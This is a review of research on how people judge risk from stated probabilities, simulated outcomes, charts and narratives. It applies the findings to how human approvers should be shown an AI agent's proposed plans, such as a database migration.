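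These problems required the reader to work something out, as an approval request can. If a request states only a 10% chance of corruption and a 20% chance of an unusable backup, the approver has to combine them, or could get the answer by counting outcomes in a long series of simulated nights. But "2% permanent data loss" needs no working out, and ten runs usually give a wrong impression of it. By Hogarth and Soyer's rule, the approver should do better with the number.

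In finance, the main evidence for simulation came from Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley in 2013. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes the task. Participants divided $100 between a risk-free fund and a risky one. Some read a description of the expected return. Others used a "risk tool", which drew possible returns from a distribution based on market history and added each one to a growing chart. Those who used the tool put more money into the risky fund and were more accurate about its expected return and probability of loss. They also saw the fund as less risky and felt more confident and better informed. The five experiments had 936 participants in all, including students in Mannheim, members of a pool run by the Yale School of Management and online workers.

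Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger found something similar in 2015. They asked 535 mostly young people to choose one of five financial products. Everyone then had to simulate the products' returns and choose again. After the simulation, people took more risk and did not regret it.

In the data behind Kaufmann's task, the stock market returned 8.95% a year and the safe fund 3.35%, so a long-term investor who avoided the market out of fear was probably making a mistake. Taking more risk isn't always better when people review an agent's plan, because a display that makes them more willing to say yes can lead them to approve bad plans as well as good ones.

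### A replication that found no effect

In 2024, a larger replication of Kaufmann's work did not find the benefit. The researchers registered their plans in advance, rebuilt the tools from the original design and sent them to Kaufmann for comments. They ran four studies with 3,804 people in the United Kingdom. The two main studies had about 173 people per condition, compared with an average of 69 in two of the original experiments.

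Participants managed a portfolio of about £100 over 20 rounds, each standing for a quarter of a year. In every round, they divided it between a deposit that paid a certain 0.83% and a stock with a variable return. Each person first explored the options with one of four tools:

- a written description of the average return and its spread, with likely ranges for any split of the money;
- a tool that showed one simulated return at a time, as a number;
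- a graph of the whole distribution;
- the risk tool, with its growing chart of simulated returns.

Some people received the tool at the start, and others only after investing for 20 rounds without it. Study 1 used a stock that earned 2.16% a quarter on average, well above the deposit. Study 2 used the same stock but added a 2% chance in each round of a crash that wiped out about 70% of its value. That brought the average return down to 0.72%, slightly below the deposit. The table gives the average share that each group put into the stock:

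| Tool | Study 1, no crash | Study 2, 2% crash risk | Study 2, tool given after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 51% | 47% | 40% |
| One return at a time | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Graph of the distribution | 55% | 53% | 49% |
| Risk tool | 53% | 56% | 48% |

Without the crash, the tool made no reliable difference to how much people invested, how risky they thought the stock was, or how confident and informed they felt. It also didn't improve their understanding. The description stated that £100 in the stock would grow to £153.30 on average over the 20 rounds, but the average estimate was later £228 among people who had read this and £272 among users of the risk tool. A few very large guesses can distort averages, but all four groups also overestimated how often the stock would end below its starting value. They thought this would happen in nearly 40 cases out of 100, while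 the true figure is about 12 if quarterly returns are independent and roughly normal.

Study 2 is the closest of these experiments to the database migration, because it includes a 2% chance of a ruinous outcome. Investing cautiously earned slightly more on average in this study, and people who read the written description were the most cautious. They put 47% into the stock, compared with 56% for users of the risk tool, and they also felt better informed. The difference in investment built up over the 20 rounds, and the researchers found none in the first investment after people used the tools.

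The description seemed to work better than the simulation, even though it never mentioned the crash. It gave an average, a standard deviation and ranges. According to it, someone who split £100 evenly would end up with between £91.96 and £108.74 in 95 cases out of 100. A crash would have left that person with about £65. The description also made clear that the stock would end at £115.43 on average and the deposit at £117.91, so readers could see that the stock was the worse bet without learning why. The result therefore supports showing people a clear comparison, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted to a stated probability such as "2% chance of losing 70%".

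The researchers considered several explanations for the difference from Kaufmann's results. Payments were similar, as were the participants' ages, incomes and familiarity with investing. Study 3 gave clearer instructions and labelled the chart better. Study 4 raised the bonuses and removed a slider setting that might have nudged people towards an even split. But in both studies, people who used the risk tool invested about as much as people who read the description. Inattention is also an unlikely explanation, because people who thought the stock was less risky invested more in it, and people tended to invest more after gains and less after losses.

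The new studies still differed from Kaufmann's in two ways. They stated quarterly returns, which look smaller than annual ones, and they asked for 20 decisions with feedback after each, where Kaufmann had asked for one. An approver usually decides about a plan once, so if the risk tool works only for single decisions, it might still help with approvals. The new studies found no effect even on the first investment, which counts against this, although those participants knew that more rounds were coming. Because the replication was large and its plans were registered, the benefit of simulated experience for investors is best treated as unproven.

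### Trials with doctors and pharmacists

Three trials in Germany tested simulation on professionals who deal with a dangerous drug. Doctors often prescribe strong opioids as a long-term treatment for chronic non-cancer pain, although the evidence for this use is weak. In *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats*, Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists to see either a fact box or an animation. The fact box was a table of benefits and harms per 100 patients. The animation had a play button and showed the benefits and harms changing over 12 months of treatment.

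Doctors learned the numbers about equally well from the two formats. Among the specialists, though, 30% of those who saw the fact box gave a correct figure for the risk of falls and fractures, compared with 15% of those who saw the animation. In every group, fewer than one doctor in ten came close to the correct figure for substantial pain relief, which is 41 patients in 100.

Nine months later, doctors who had seen the animation reported giving strong opioids to about 2 fewer patients in every 100 than doctors who had seen the fact box, after adjustment for their initial prescribing. The difference for weak opioids was about 5 in 100 among general practitioners and 3 in 100 among specialists.

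The effects are small and rest on doctors' own accounts, which nobody checked against prescriptions. The survey showed the doctors what they had said they intended to do and asked them to adjust it with a slider, which made it easy to report that they had followed their plan. Nearly 30% of the doctors had dropped out by then. The trials were also exploratory and compared seven kinds of treatment, so some differences could be due to chance, though the reduction in opioids appeared in both groups of doctors.

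Simulation did less well with pharmacists. In *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids*, Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues (2021) tested the same two formats on 300 pharmacists. Before the trial, both groups thought that about 84 patients in 100 would get substantial pain relief. Afterwards, the average estimate was 67 with the fact box and 73 with the animated simulation, so the fact box brought estimates closer to the true figure of 41. The fact box also did better on nausea, constipation and vomiting.

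At nine months, 133 pharmacists reported how often they recommended alternatives to opioids. Those who had seen the animation reported increases for three of the four alternatives, while those who had seen the fact box reported an increase for one. But the increases were around two patients in 100 or less, and when the researchers compared the two groups directly, they found no difference for any of the alternatives.

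Few of the professionals explored the simulation. Under 5% of the doctors ran it more than once or used its filters. Among the 150 pharmacists who received it, two ran it again and 13 used the filters. If an approval request relied on busy staff to replay runs or open branches, few probably would. However, these trials took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health workers had even less time than usual.

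The animation wasn't simulated experience in the strict sense either, because it displayed known frequencies as they changed over time and didn't draw random patients. Every viewer saw the same figures, so no one could miss a rare harm by chance. The animation also showed when the benefits and harms occur, which the fact box left out. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that watching benefits fade and harms emerge may have strengthened the doctors' resolve to end treatment earlier. If so, the information about timing produced the effect, and a table with one column per quarter might have worked just as well.

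### When people get both forms

An approval request could include both the 2% and the ten runs, but people often neglect a description once they have experienced outcomes themselves. Lejarraga and Gonzalez found in 2011 that people who had read full descriptions and could also sample outcomes often chose as if they had never read the descriptions. Hertwig and Wulff describe an analysis of 14 well-known oddities in how people choose between described gambles. Most disappeared or reversed after a few choices with feedback, even though the complete descriptions were still available.

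It also matters whether a warning comes before or after experience. In experiments by Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), a warning about a rare risk had less effect on people who had already made a series of safe choices than on people who got it at the start. An early warning can also have a lasting effect, because the first cautious choice becomes the default for later ones. This would favour stating the 2% in an approval request before showing any runs, since a reader who has just seen ten clean nights is in much the same position as the participants who were warned late.

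Approvers also bring their own experience. Someone would have to approve 35 migrations like the one in the example to have an even chance of seeing a permanent loss. Until they see one, their experience suggests that the warning is exaggerated. A recent loss can make them too cautious instead. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers who drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe crash and then began to return to their old habits. An approver who lost data last month may refuse a plan that should be approved, whatever the request shows.

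However, in the 2024 replication's study with the crash, the group that read the description after 20 rounds of investing invested the least, at 40%. Their experience had not stopped them from responding to the description. One likely reason is that some of them had already seen a crash. With a 2% risk in each round, about a third would have seen one during those 20 rounds, and the description then confirmed that the stock was a poor bet. A warning seems to have less effect after safe experience, but it may have more effect on people who have seen the bad outcome. Designers therefore have a reason to include that outcome in the runs shown beside a warning and to label it with its true frequency.

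An agent may also offer two plans but have rollouts for only one. Tiede and colleagues tested a similar choice with gambles, describing one option and letting people sample the other. People showed no general preference for either the described or the sampled option. In the first experiment, they drew about 18 samples when they could sample only one option, compared with 11 from each option when they had to sample both.

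### From gambles to plans

The findings from the gamble experiments that apply best to approvals are about how much people look at before they decide. When Hau and colleagues made the rewards ten times larger, people drew 33 samples instead of 11, but a gap of 13 points remained. In another experiment that Wulff and colleagues list, people drew about 25 samples for the first problem in a series and only nine for the thirtieth. They may have become more efficient, but an approver who handles many requests would probably also read fewer runs per request, and so miss more of the rare outcomes.

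The experiments did not test the quality of the forecast, because the researchers set the odds themselves. Every draw came from the true distribution, or in Kaufmann's case from real market history. The results therefore describe how people read a correct simulation, and an approver can't assume that the simulation is correct.

Gambles also leave out most of what might make rollouts useful. A person who samples a gamble sees a number but not why it occurred, so these experiments can't detect the benefit of spotting a weak point such as the untested backup. They also can't detect the harm when a vivid detail in one run leads the approver to fix something that hardly matters.

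A direct test would use plans that researchers have already carried out many times in a disposable copy of the system, so that they know the true risks. Some approvers would read the probabilities and main causes of failure, and others would see rollouts containing the same facts. The test would need to include plans worth approving and plans worth refusing, and the researchers would score the two kinds separately, along with any changes approvers asked for. Approval rates alone would be ambiguous, as in the investment studies, where greater willingness to take a risk could mean better understanding or misplaced confidence.

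## Experiments on drawing sampled outcomes as pictures

Someone who watches simulated outcomes one after another has to remember and count them. A picture can reduce that work, because people compare positions on a chart much faster than they read. Researchers who study charts have tested several ways of drawing samples, mostly on people recruited online and with outcomes simple enough to plot as a point or a line. Whether the samples helped depended heavily on what people had to work out from them.

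### Animated draws

A hypothetical outcome plot animates random draws, one per frame. A plot of how long a migration might take would show one horizontal line in each frame, at the height of one simulated duration, and the line would jump up and down between frames. The axis stays fixed so that viewers can compare frames. If the chart covers two quantities, each frame has two lines.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested the format on 288 people, who answered questions about chemicals in vials of seawater. A third of them saw the animation, which moved on every 400 milliseconds and had buttons for pausing and stepping through it. Another third saw error bars, which marked the average and a range covering 95% of the vials. The rest saw violin plots, shapes that are widest at the most common values. Most of the questions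 about several chemicals asked in how many vials out of 100 there was more of chemical B than of chemical A. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Comparison | True answer | Animated draws | Violin plots | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B a little higher on average, both vary widely | 59 | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| B higher on average, both vary less | 76 | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B a little higher on average, both vary very little | 96 | 9 | 45 | 54 |
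| As in the first row, but A and B rise and fall together | 85 | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B compared with both A and a third chemical | 66 | 14 | 37 | 36 |

In the 76% case, over half of the people who saw error bars answered about 50 points too low. B was higher on average, so any answer below 50 had to be wrong.

The static charts are hard to use because the answer depends on a calculation that nobody does by eye. For quantities that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, it is

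$$P(B>A)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ stands for an average, $\sigma$ for a standard deviation, $\rho$ for the correlation between the two quantities, and $\Phi$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the averages are 5 apart and both standard deviations are 15, the answer is 59% with no correlation and 85% with a correlation of 0.95. Error bars and violin plots look the same in both cases. In the animation, viewers can see the two lines move together and count how often B is on top. An approver faces a similar problem when two failures may have a common cause.

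The missing correlation accounts for less than half of the error, though. Someone who read the static chart perfectly and assumed independence would have answered 59 and been wrong by 26 points, but the average error was 60 or more. Hullman and colleagues suspect that many people didn't know how to make a good guess.

The advantage mostly disappeared for questions about a single quantity. When a chemical varied widely, people who watched the animation misjudged its average by 9.6 units, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars. In one question, similar to judging a rare risk, people estimated how often the measurement was above a marked value. The true answer was 5% or 95%, depending on which side of the average the mark lay. Viewers of the animation were wrong by 14 percentage points on average, and viewers of the static charts by 21 and 35. Random variation in the frames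 can't explain much of the animation viewers' error, because they watched a median of 89 frames, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. An approver who has to tell a 2% risk from a 10% risk therefore shouldn't have to estimate it from an animation.

### Would a sentence do as well?

Stephen Few, who teaches data visualisation, attacked the study in *HOPs, Skips, and Jumps to Silly Visualizations* (Perceptual Edge, 2016). Few mainly objected that the questions suited a display that people can count from. Computers count faster and more reliably than people, so a lay reader would be better off with one plain sentence giving the number of times out of 100 that B comes out highest. Few also thought it strange to ask how often one quantity exceeds another.

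The question is natural for an approver who is choosing between two plans and wants to know how often Sunday's migration would turn out better than tonight's. But Few is right that software could count this and state the result. Hullman and colleagues concede in their paper that the best display for any specific question is one that gives the answer. They wanted a general display for people who might ask many different questions. In an approval request, the designer should state the chance of every outcome already known to matter. Drawing the samples can add something only where the designer doesn't know what the approver will want to ask.

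Animated draws also have much less of an advantage over a better static chart. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (2020), ran two experiments and analysed the answers of 1,743 and 1,830 people. Players in an imaginary contest could rent a special boulder that slid farther on ice and would beat an opponent's standard boulder 57% of the time. One group saw error bars for how precisely scientists knew the average slide. Another saw error bars for where individual slides would land. In the first experiment, the first group put the chance of winning at 86% and the second put it at 67%.

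The second experiment added animated draws, which did about as well as the bars for individual slides. People offered 49 "Ice Dollars" for the special boulder after seeing the animation and 52 after seeing those bars, compared with 88 after seeing the bars for the average. A player who cared only about average winnings would have offered 17.50, so even with the two better displays, people offered almost three times the correct amount. When the special boulder had a 76% chance of winning, offers with both of these displays were close to correct.

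The improvement therefore came from showing how much single outcomes vary, which doesn't require animation. An agent could easily make the same mistake in an approval request. Suppose it simulates 5,000 nights of the database migration and reports an average outage of 9.6 minutes, give or take one minute. The average is precise, but no single night has an outage of about that length. Nearly all nights have no outage, and about one in twelve has an outage of two hours.

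### Quantile dotplots

A quantile dotplot is a still picture of a small, representative set of simulated outcomes. A computer sorts all the simulated outcomes from lowest to highest, divides the list into equal parts and draws one dot at the middle value of each part. Dots with similar values stack into columns. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance, so a reader who wants to know the chance that a bus comes within ten minutes counts the dots at ten minutes or less and multiplies by 5%.

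The set isn't random, so luck can't distort it, but it can still miss a rare outcome. If the computer sorts the nights of the migration from best to worst, a 20-dot plot will always have 18 clean nights, two outages and no permanent loss. Each dot represents 5% of the nights and shows the outcome in the middle of that 5%. The loss occurs only in the worst 2% of nights, and the middle of the last 5% falls just short of them. A 50-dot plot has 45 clean nights, four outages and one loss, which matches the true chances exactly, whereas a random set of 50 nights would contain no loss 36% of the time. This is a good reason to choose the displayed runs by their place in the distribution, provided the designer knows the frequencies and uses enough runs to include the rarest outcome that matters.

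*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared 20-dot plots with animated draws, 95% intervals and density plots (smooth curves that are higher where outcomes are more likely). The 622 participants ran an imaginary sports team. In each of 32 rounds, they saw the points their team might score with and without a new player, estimated how often the team would score more with the player, and decided whether to hire. Hiring cost $1 million and improved the chance of winning a $3.17 million award. Participants earned a real bonus based on their results.

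The average errors in the estimates were 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with densities, 14.0 with animated draws and 14.8 with intervals. The animation did only slightly worse than in the 2015 experiment, but the static charts did much better than those in 2015, which had errors of at least 35 points on comparisons of this kind. One reason may be that all the true answers lay between 55 and 95, so a person who always answered 75 would have been wrong by only about 13 points. Comparing the published errors with that figure is rough because they come from a fitted model, but it suggests that the animation helped people little with this question.

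Few users of the animated draws counted how often the player's line was ahead, although this was all they had to do and should have given animation an advantage. Of the 121 who gave a usable description of their method, 19 mentioned counting changes in the order of the draws, while 77 judged how far apart the two sets of outcomes were and didn't mention how widely each set varied. Users of every format commonly took this shortcut, and 29% of all users changed their method partway through. Kale and colleagues suspect that having to do two tasks pushed people towards easier methods. If so, animation is a poor choice for an approver who is busy with other work.

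### Accurate judgements and good decisions

Dotplots led to the best estimates but not the best hiring decisions. Hiring the player was worth the $1 million fee only if it raised the chance of winning from 50% to at least about 81.5%, since the expected gain was $3.17 million times the increase in that chance. When scores varied little, people shown density plots made decisions close to that threshold. People shown dotplots hired too readily, while those shown intervals or animated draws were too reluctant to hire. When scores varied widely, all groups hired too readily. On average, people were equally likely to hire or not when the chance of winning with the player was 9.5 percentage points below the threshold. Density plots and intervals led to the least bias in that case.

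To find out where such errors come from, Wu and colleagues use the same comparison with a perfect reasoner as in the car park example, which they call the rational-agent benchmark. The reasoner's score without the display is the baseline, $R_\varnothing$, and the score with it is the benchmark, $R_V$. The difference is the most that the display can be worth:

$$\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$$

People's own average score is $B$. It can be low even if they took in plenty of information. Suppose someone answers "60" whenever the true figure is 80, and "50" whenever it is 60. Both answers are wrong, but anyone who knew the pattern could translate them and choose correctly. The score after such a translation is the calibrated score, $R_B$. It splits the shortfall into two parts:

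$$\text{belief loss}=\frac{R_V-R_B}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{optimisation loss}=\frac{R_B-B}{\Delta}$$

Belief loss is information that people never got from the display. Optimisation loss is information that they got but didn't use well.

In the hiring experiment, the baseline was $1.57 million per round and the benchmark was $1.77 million, so a chart could add at most $0.20 million per round. People's decisions scored above the baseline and fairly close to the benchmark. Decisions based on their stated estimates would have scored much worse, but translation improved those scores considerably. People had evidently learned more from the charts than their estimates suggested, and their decisions were nearly as good as that information allowed.

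Wu and colleagues point out that participants estimated how often the team would score more points with the player, but their payment depended on winning the award. The chance of winning was also easier to read from the charts. These differences weaken the case that judging and deciding are different mental processes. A test of approval displays would have the same flaw if people estimated how likely the agent was to hit any error, but their approvals were scored by whether data survived.

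In *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023) gave people almost identical judgment and decision tasks. They asked one group "What is the best option?" and another "What do you choose?", with the same five options and the same charts. The first experiment, with 300 people, found no clear difference between the groups. In the second, a harder experiment with 301 people, those who chose did slightly better than those who judged. The judging group more often picked the option to do nothing. The effects were small, and none of the charts was animated. Still, researchers who want to know whether a display improves approvals would do well to measure approvals instead of asking people how risky a plan looks.

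In an earlier experiment, from 2018, Fernandes and colleagues had people decide when to leave for a bus stop in each of 40 rounds. Leaving early meant a long wait, and leaving late meant missing the bus and waiting for one scheduled half an hour later. The displays included dotplots, densities, intervals, written probabilities and a curve of the chance that the bus had come by each minute. They concluded that 50-dot plots and the curve worked best. With 50 dots, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the maximum, but a good score like this can mislead without a baseline.

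According to Wu and colleagues, however, someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned 90% to 96% of the maximum, depending on the payment scheme. When they ranked the displays by average earnings over all rounds, written probabilities came first under all three schemes, while the 50-dot plots came fourth, fourth and eighth. The two rankings aren't fully comparable, because Fernandes and colleagues looked at the last round, after people had practised, and Wu and colleagues couldn't reproduce all the original calculations.

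Most displays conveyed well over half of the useful information about the bus, but people lost much of their potential gain when they used it to decide when to leave. Directly comparing what each choice would lead to might fix that problem, which a clearer picture wouldn't solve. The baseline also matters in experiments on approvals, because if 95% of the plans should be approved, a group can get 95% of its decisions right by approving every plan, without learning anything from the display.

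### Hurricane tracks

Storm forecasts are the best-known case in which the public sees whole simulated trajectories. An ensemble display draws many possible tracks of the storm on one map. A summary display, such as the cone that the US National Hurricane Center publishes, shows a few statistics instead. The cone shows the expected track and widens with time because the storm's position becomes harder to predict. Its width does not represent the storm's size or strength.

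Many people misread the cone that hurricane forecasts use to show where the storm's center may go. When Ruginski, Boone and colleagues compared forecast displays, non-experts who saw a cone expected more damage where the cone was wider, and expected the damage to come later. People who saw separate tracks expected less damage but also thought the forecast was less uncertain. In a 2018 study by Boone and colleagues, residents were more inclined to evacuate if they lived inside the cone, although the risk extends beyond its edge.

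Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, investigated which features of the cone and ensemble displays lead people to different judgements. According to the summary of their two experiments in the Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia*, viewers of the cone tended to mistake its width for the size of the storm. Viewers of the ensemble wrongly thought the storm would be weaker the farther a place was from the centre of the tracks. They also paid too much attention to exactly where single tracks ran, although the density of tracks indicated the probability.

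*The Powerful Influence of Marks*, a later study by Padilla and colleagues, found that people expected more damage at a location if one of the tracks crossed it. Each track comes from one simulation, and another run of the same model would put the lines in slightly different places. A town five kilometres from a track is in practically the same danger as a town underneath it. In comments that Newswise published about maps of Hurricane Irma, the researchers called ensembles promising for broad decisions, such as which regions to evacuate, but not necessarily the best way to communicate the impact on a specific place.

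People can make the same mistake with rollouts of an agent's plan. If one run in 50 ends with the warehouse unable to print labels, the warehouse manager may treat it as a forecast about the warehouse. But the outage affected the warehouse in that run by chance, and in other runs it might stop card payments or lock staff out of the stock system. The general finding that an outage disrupts whatever depends on the database deserves more weight than which department was affected in one run.

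A designer can reduce the role of chance by choosing which trajectories to draw. In 2019, Liu, Padilla and colleagues developed a method that selects a small set of representative storm tracks from a large ensemble. It does for paths roughly what a quantile dotplot does for single numbers, but the selection is harder because paths have no single order from lowest to highest. Even in a well-chosen set, a line may still cross a reader's town.

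Trajectories can also be shown one at a time in an animation. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (2018). Participants saw a year of monthly job figures and decided whether they came from a growing job market or a flat one, using a display of how much each kind of year can vary by chance. In the first experiment, 50 people needed less evidence to answer correctly with an animated display than with error bars.

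The second experiment compared animated lines, each showing a whole simulated year, with 50 such lines drawn on top of one another. People did better with the animation at 400 milliseconds per line. At 100 milliseconds, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The benefit came largely from a minority of people who did very poorly, most of whom saw the overlaid lines. Overlaying lines may confuse some readers even if most do well. No participant estimated the chance of a bad outcome, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether animation would help someone judge a 2% risk.

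### When the outcomes are texts or screens

Animated draws depend on viewers taking in each one quickly. People can see within 400 milliseconds which of two lines is higher, and they can form an impression of the average position of many lines without trying to remember each one. Text takes longer. A 60-word account of one rollout takes about 15 seconds to read, so reading as many rollouts as the median viewer in 2015 saw frames would take about 22 minutes instead of 36 seconds. Simulated screens fall between the two. If two screens appeared one after the other in the same position, a person might notice a missing button but not a wrong digit in an account balance.

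A designer has to reduce each text rollout to a few marks so that people can compare them at a glance. For the migration, the 50-dot plot could colour each dot by its outcome, and each dot could open the full account of its run. The dots would also need a mark for the state of the backup, since people can't tell that from the outcome alone.

Fixed positions matter for text as well. Hullman and colleagues kept the axis still so that only the outcomes moved. A table of rollouts can do the same by putting the state of the backup, the length of the outage and the data lost in the same columns for every run. If a language model describes each rollout in free-form prose, two identical outcomes may look different and an important difference may be hard to find.

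The strongest evidence for drawing samples comes from comparisons between two quantities, so it may help to show plans in pairs. Each row could show one simulated night, with the outcomes of tonight's migration and Sunday's under the same conditions. The approver could see how often Sunday's plan does better, and whether it avoids the loss or only shortens an outage. The software should also print the counts, because few people in the hiring experiment counted for themselves.

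Full accounts are useful only if people open them. In the 2015 experiment, 35% of viewers used the animation's controls on the first screen, but only about 10% did on later ones. An interface could therefore open the account of the worst run automatically. This would draw attention to that run, much as a track over a town does. The run would need a label showing its frequency, as any worst-case panel does.

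## Experiments on judging the future from a single story

An approver who opens the account of one run, or who gets only a single narrative, has to judge the plan from a story. A good story is convincing because each event leads to the next. Each event the writer adds makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true, because every event in it has to happen.

### Added detail and the conjunction fallacy

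The chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. In one version of their best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. The students seemed to judge how well each description fitted Linda rather than how many people it covered.

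A plausible cause can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students, and then 115 people at a forecasting congress, about events in 1983. Some people judged an outcome alone, while others judged the same outcome together with something that might lead to it. These are their average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses):

| Outcome | Who judged it | Outcome alone | With a possible cause |
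|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (California earthquake) |
| The US and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russian invasion of Poland) |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in oil prices) |

Most of the forecasters were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Like the people who saw only the longer version, an approver who gets one narrative has no shorter description to compare it with.

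Some of the errors probably come from people misreading the question, a common objection. For example, they may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But 57% of students still made the mistake when the statement said "whether or not" Linda was a feminist. In a dice game for real money, 65% of 125 students bet on a sequence that couldn't come up unless a shorter sequence on offer came up too. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce such errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make them in ordinary decisions.

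Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios bias people towards expecting a plan to succeed. A plan succeeds through one chain of likely steps but can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. If each of a plan's ten steps independently works 97% of the time, the whole plan works only $0.97^{10} \approx 74\%$ of the time. A narrative of the ten steps reassures the reader at each one without conveying the 26% chance of failure. The database migration leaves less room for this error because the night its narrative describes happens about nine times in ten.

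Each rollout is also a story, and an approver who reads one closely may find it convincing for the same reasons. But people can count rollouts. In another of the 1983 experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group. Among students asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. Counting rollouts should help in the same way, since the runs with both a corrupted copy and a bad backup can't outnumber all the runs with a corrupted copy.

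### Imagining and explaining an outcome

A story can make an outcome seem more likely even if the reader learns nothing new from it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students were asked before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win–loss record did not differ. Asking some students to also explain the outcome they had imagined did not strengthen the effect.

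Carroll suggested that people judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes a different mechanism. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. As they do, they look for supporting evidence and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. They don't do the same for other outcomes, so they become more confident in the imagined one and less confident in the others.

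The effect can last and can influence what people do. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites an experiment in which people who had explained a theory remained more confident in it a week later. In a 1982 experiment by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

Most people in these experiments produced the story or explanation themselves, while an approver reads one the agent wrote. Reading may have a weaker effect, although the forecasters in 1982 only read about an invasion of Poland and still gave higher estimates. An agent's account also differs from a researcher's because the agent describes its own plan and asks permission to carry it out. People may already trust such plans too much.

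Imagining an event several times can strengthen the effect. This could be a problem for rollouts, because an approver who sees nine clean nights in a row goes through nearly the same success story nine times. Each clean run is some evidence that the plan is safe, but the approver may feel much safer than so few runs justify.

### Reading several scenarios

The obvious way to counter one persuasive story is to add others that end differently. Companies and governments do this in scenario planning, where they prepare for several possible futures instead of forecasting one. If scenario planning works as intended, people should give wider ranges for what might happen and feel less sure of any single forecast.

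In experiments published in 1993, Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share after working with scenarios. He explained this as one bias offsetting another. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but the detail in a scenario makes an extreme outcome seem more believable, so they stretch the range to include it. The experiments had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question for longer.

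In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or, in the control group, none, and then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The number and type of scenarios also affected how uncertain people were about the possible values. Confidence that a forecast is right and uncertainty about what could happen are separate judgements, and more information can increase both. An approver who has read ten rollouts might therefore see that the plan could turn out in several ways and still feel surer of the decision to approve.

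Experienced professionals became neither more nor less confident on average. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops for US transport planners, shippers and other experts who were advising on real projects. At an ocean port, participants judged 15 possible investments before and after a day spent on several scenarios. Nearly 70% of their judgements changed, but their average confidence only went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale based on probability. In general, experts became more favourable to an investment that did well in the scenario they had worked on, and less favourable to one that did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred to make some investments in more flexible ways. These workshops had no control group either.

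A good display should make people more confident about safe plans and less confident about dangerous ones, so average confidence is the wrong measure for approvals. The shift towards flexibility is more encouraging. In the migration, the flexible choice is to approve the plan on condition that the agent tests the backup first.

Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, 68 business students forecast demand for six products from 20 weeks of sales figures. Some also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. Forecasts missed the true average of 125 units by an average of 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with mild scenarios and 23.4 with strong ones. The scenarios didn't make people expect more variation in demand, and nearly everyone expected too little. The errors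 were probably larger with scenarios because people favoured whichever scenario agreed with the latest week's sales and discounted the other.

The researchers generated the sales figures as random variation around a fixed average, so the scenarios contained nothing useful and a perfect forecaster would have ignored them. Rollouts from a good world model do contain information, but approvers might still favour whichever run most resembles their latest migration.

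Pairing opposite stories has another drawback. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen an opposing one. A sampled outcome in which the night goes smoothly might likewise look even safer when shown next to a disastrous one.

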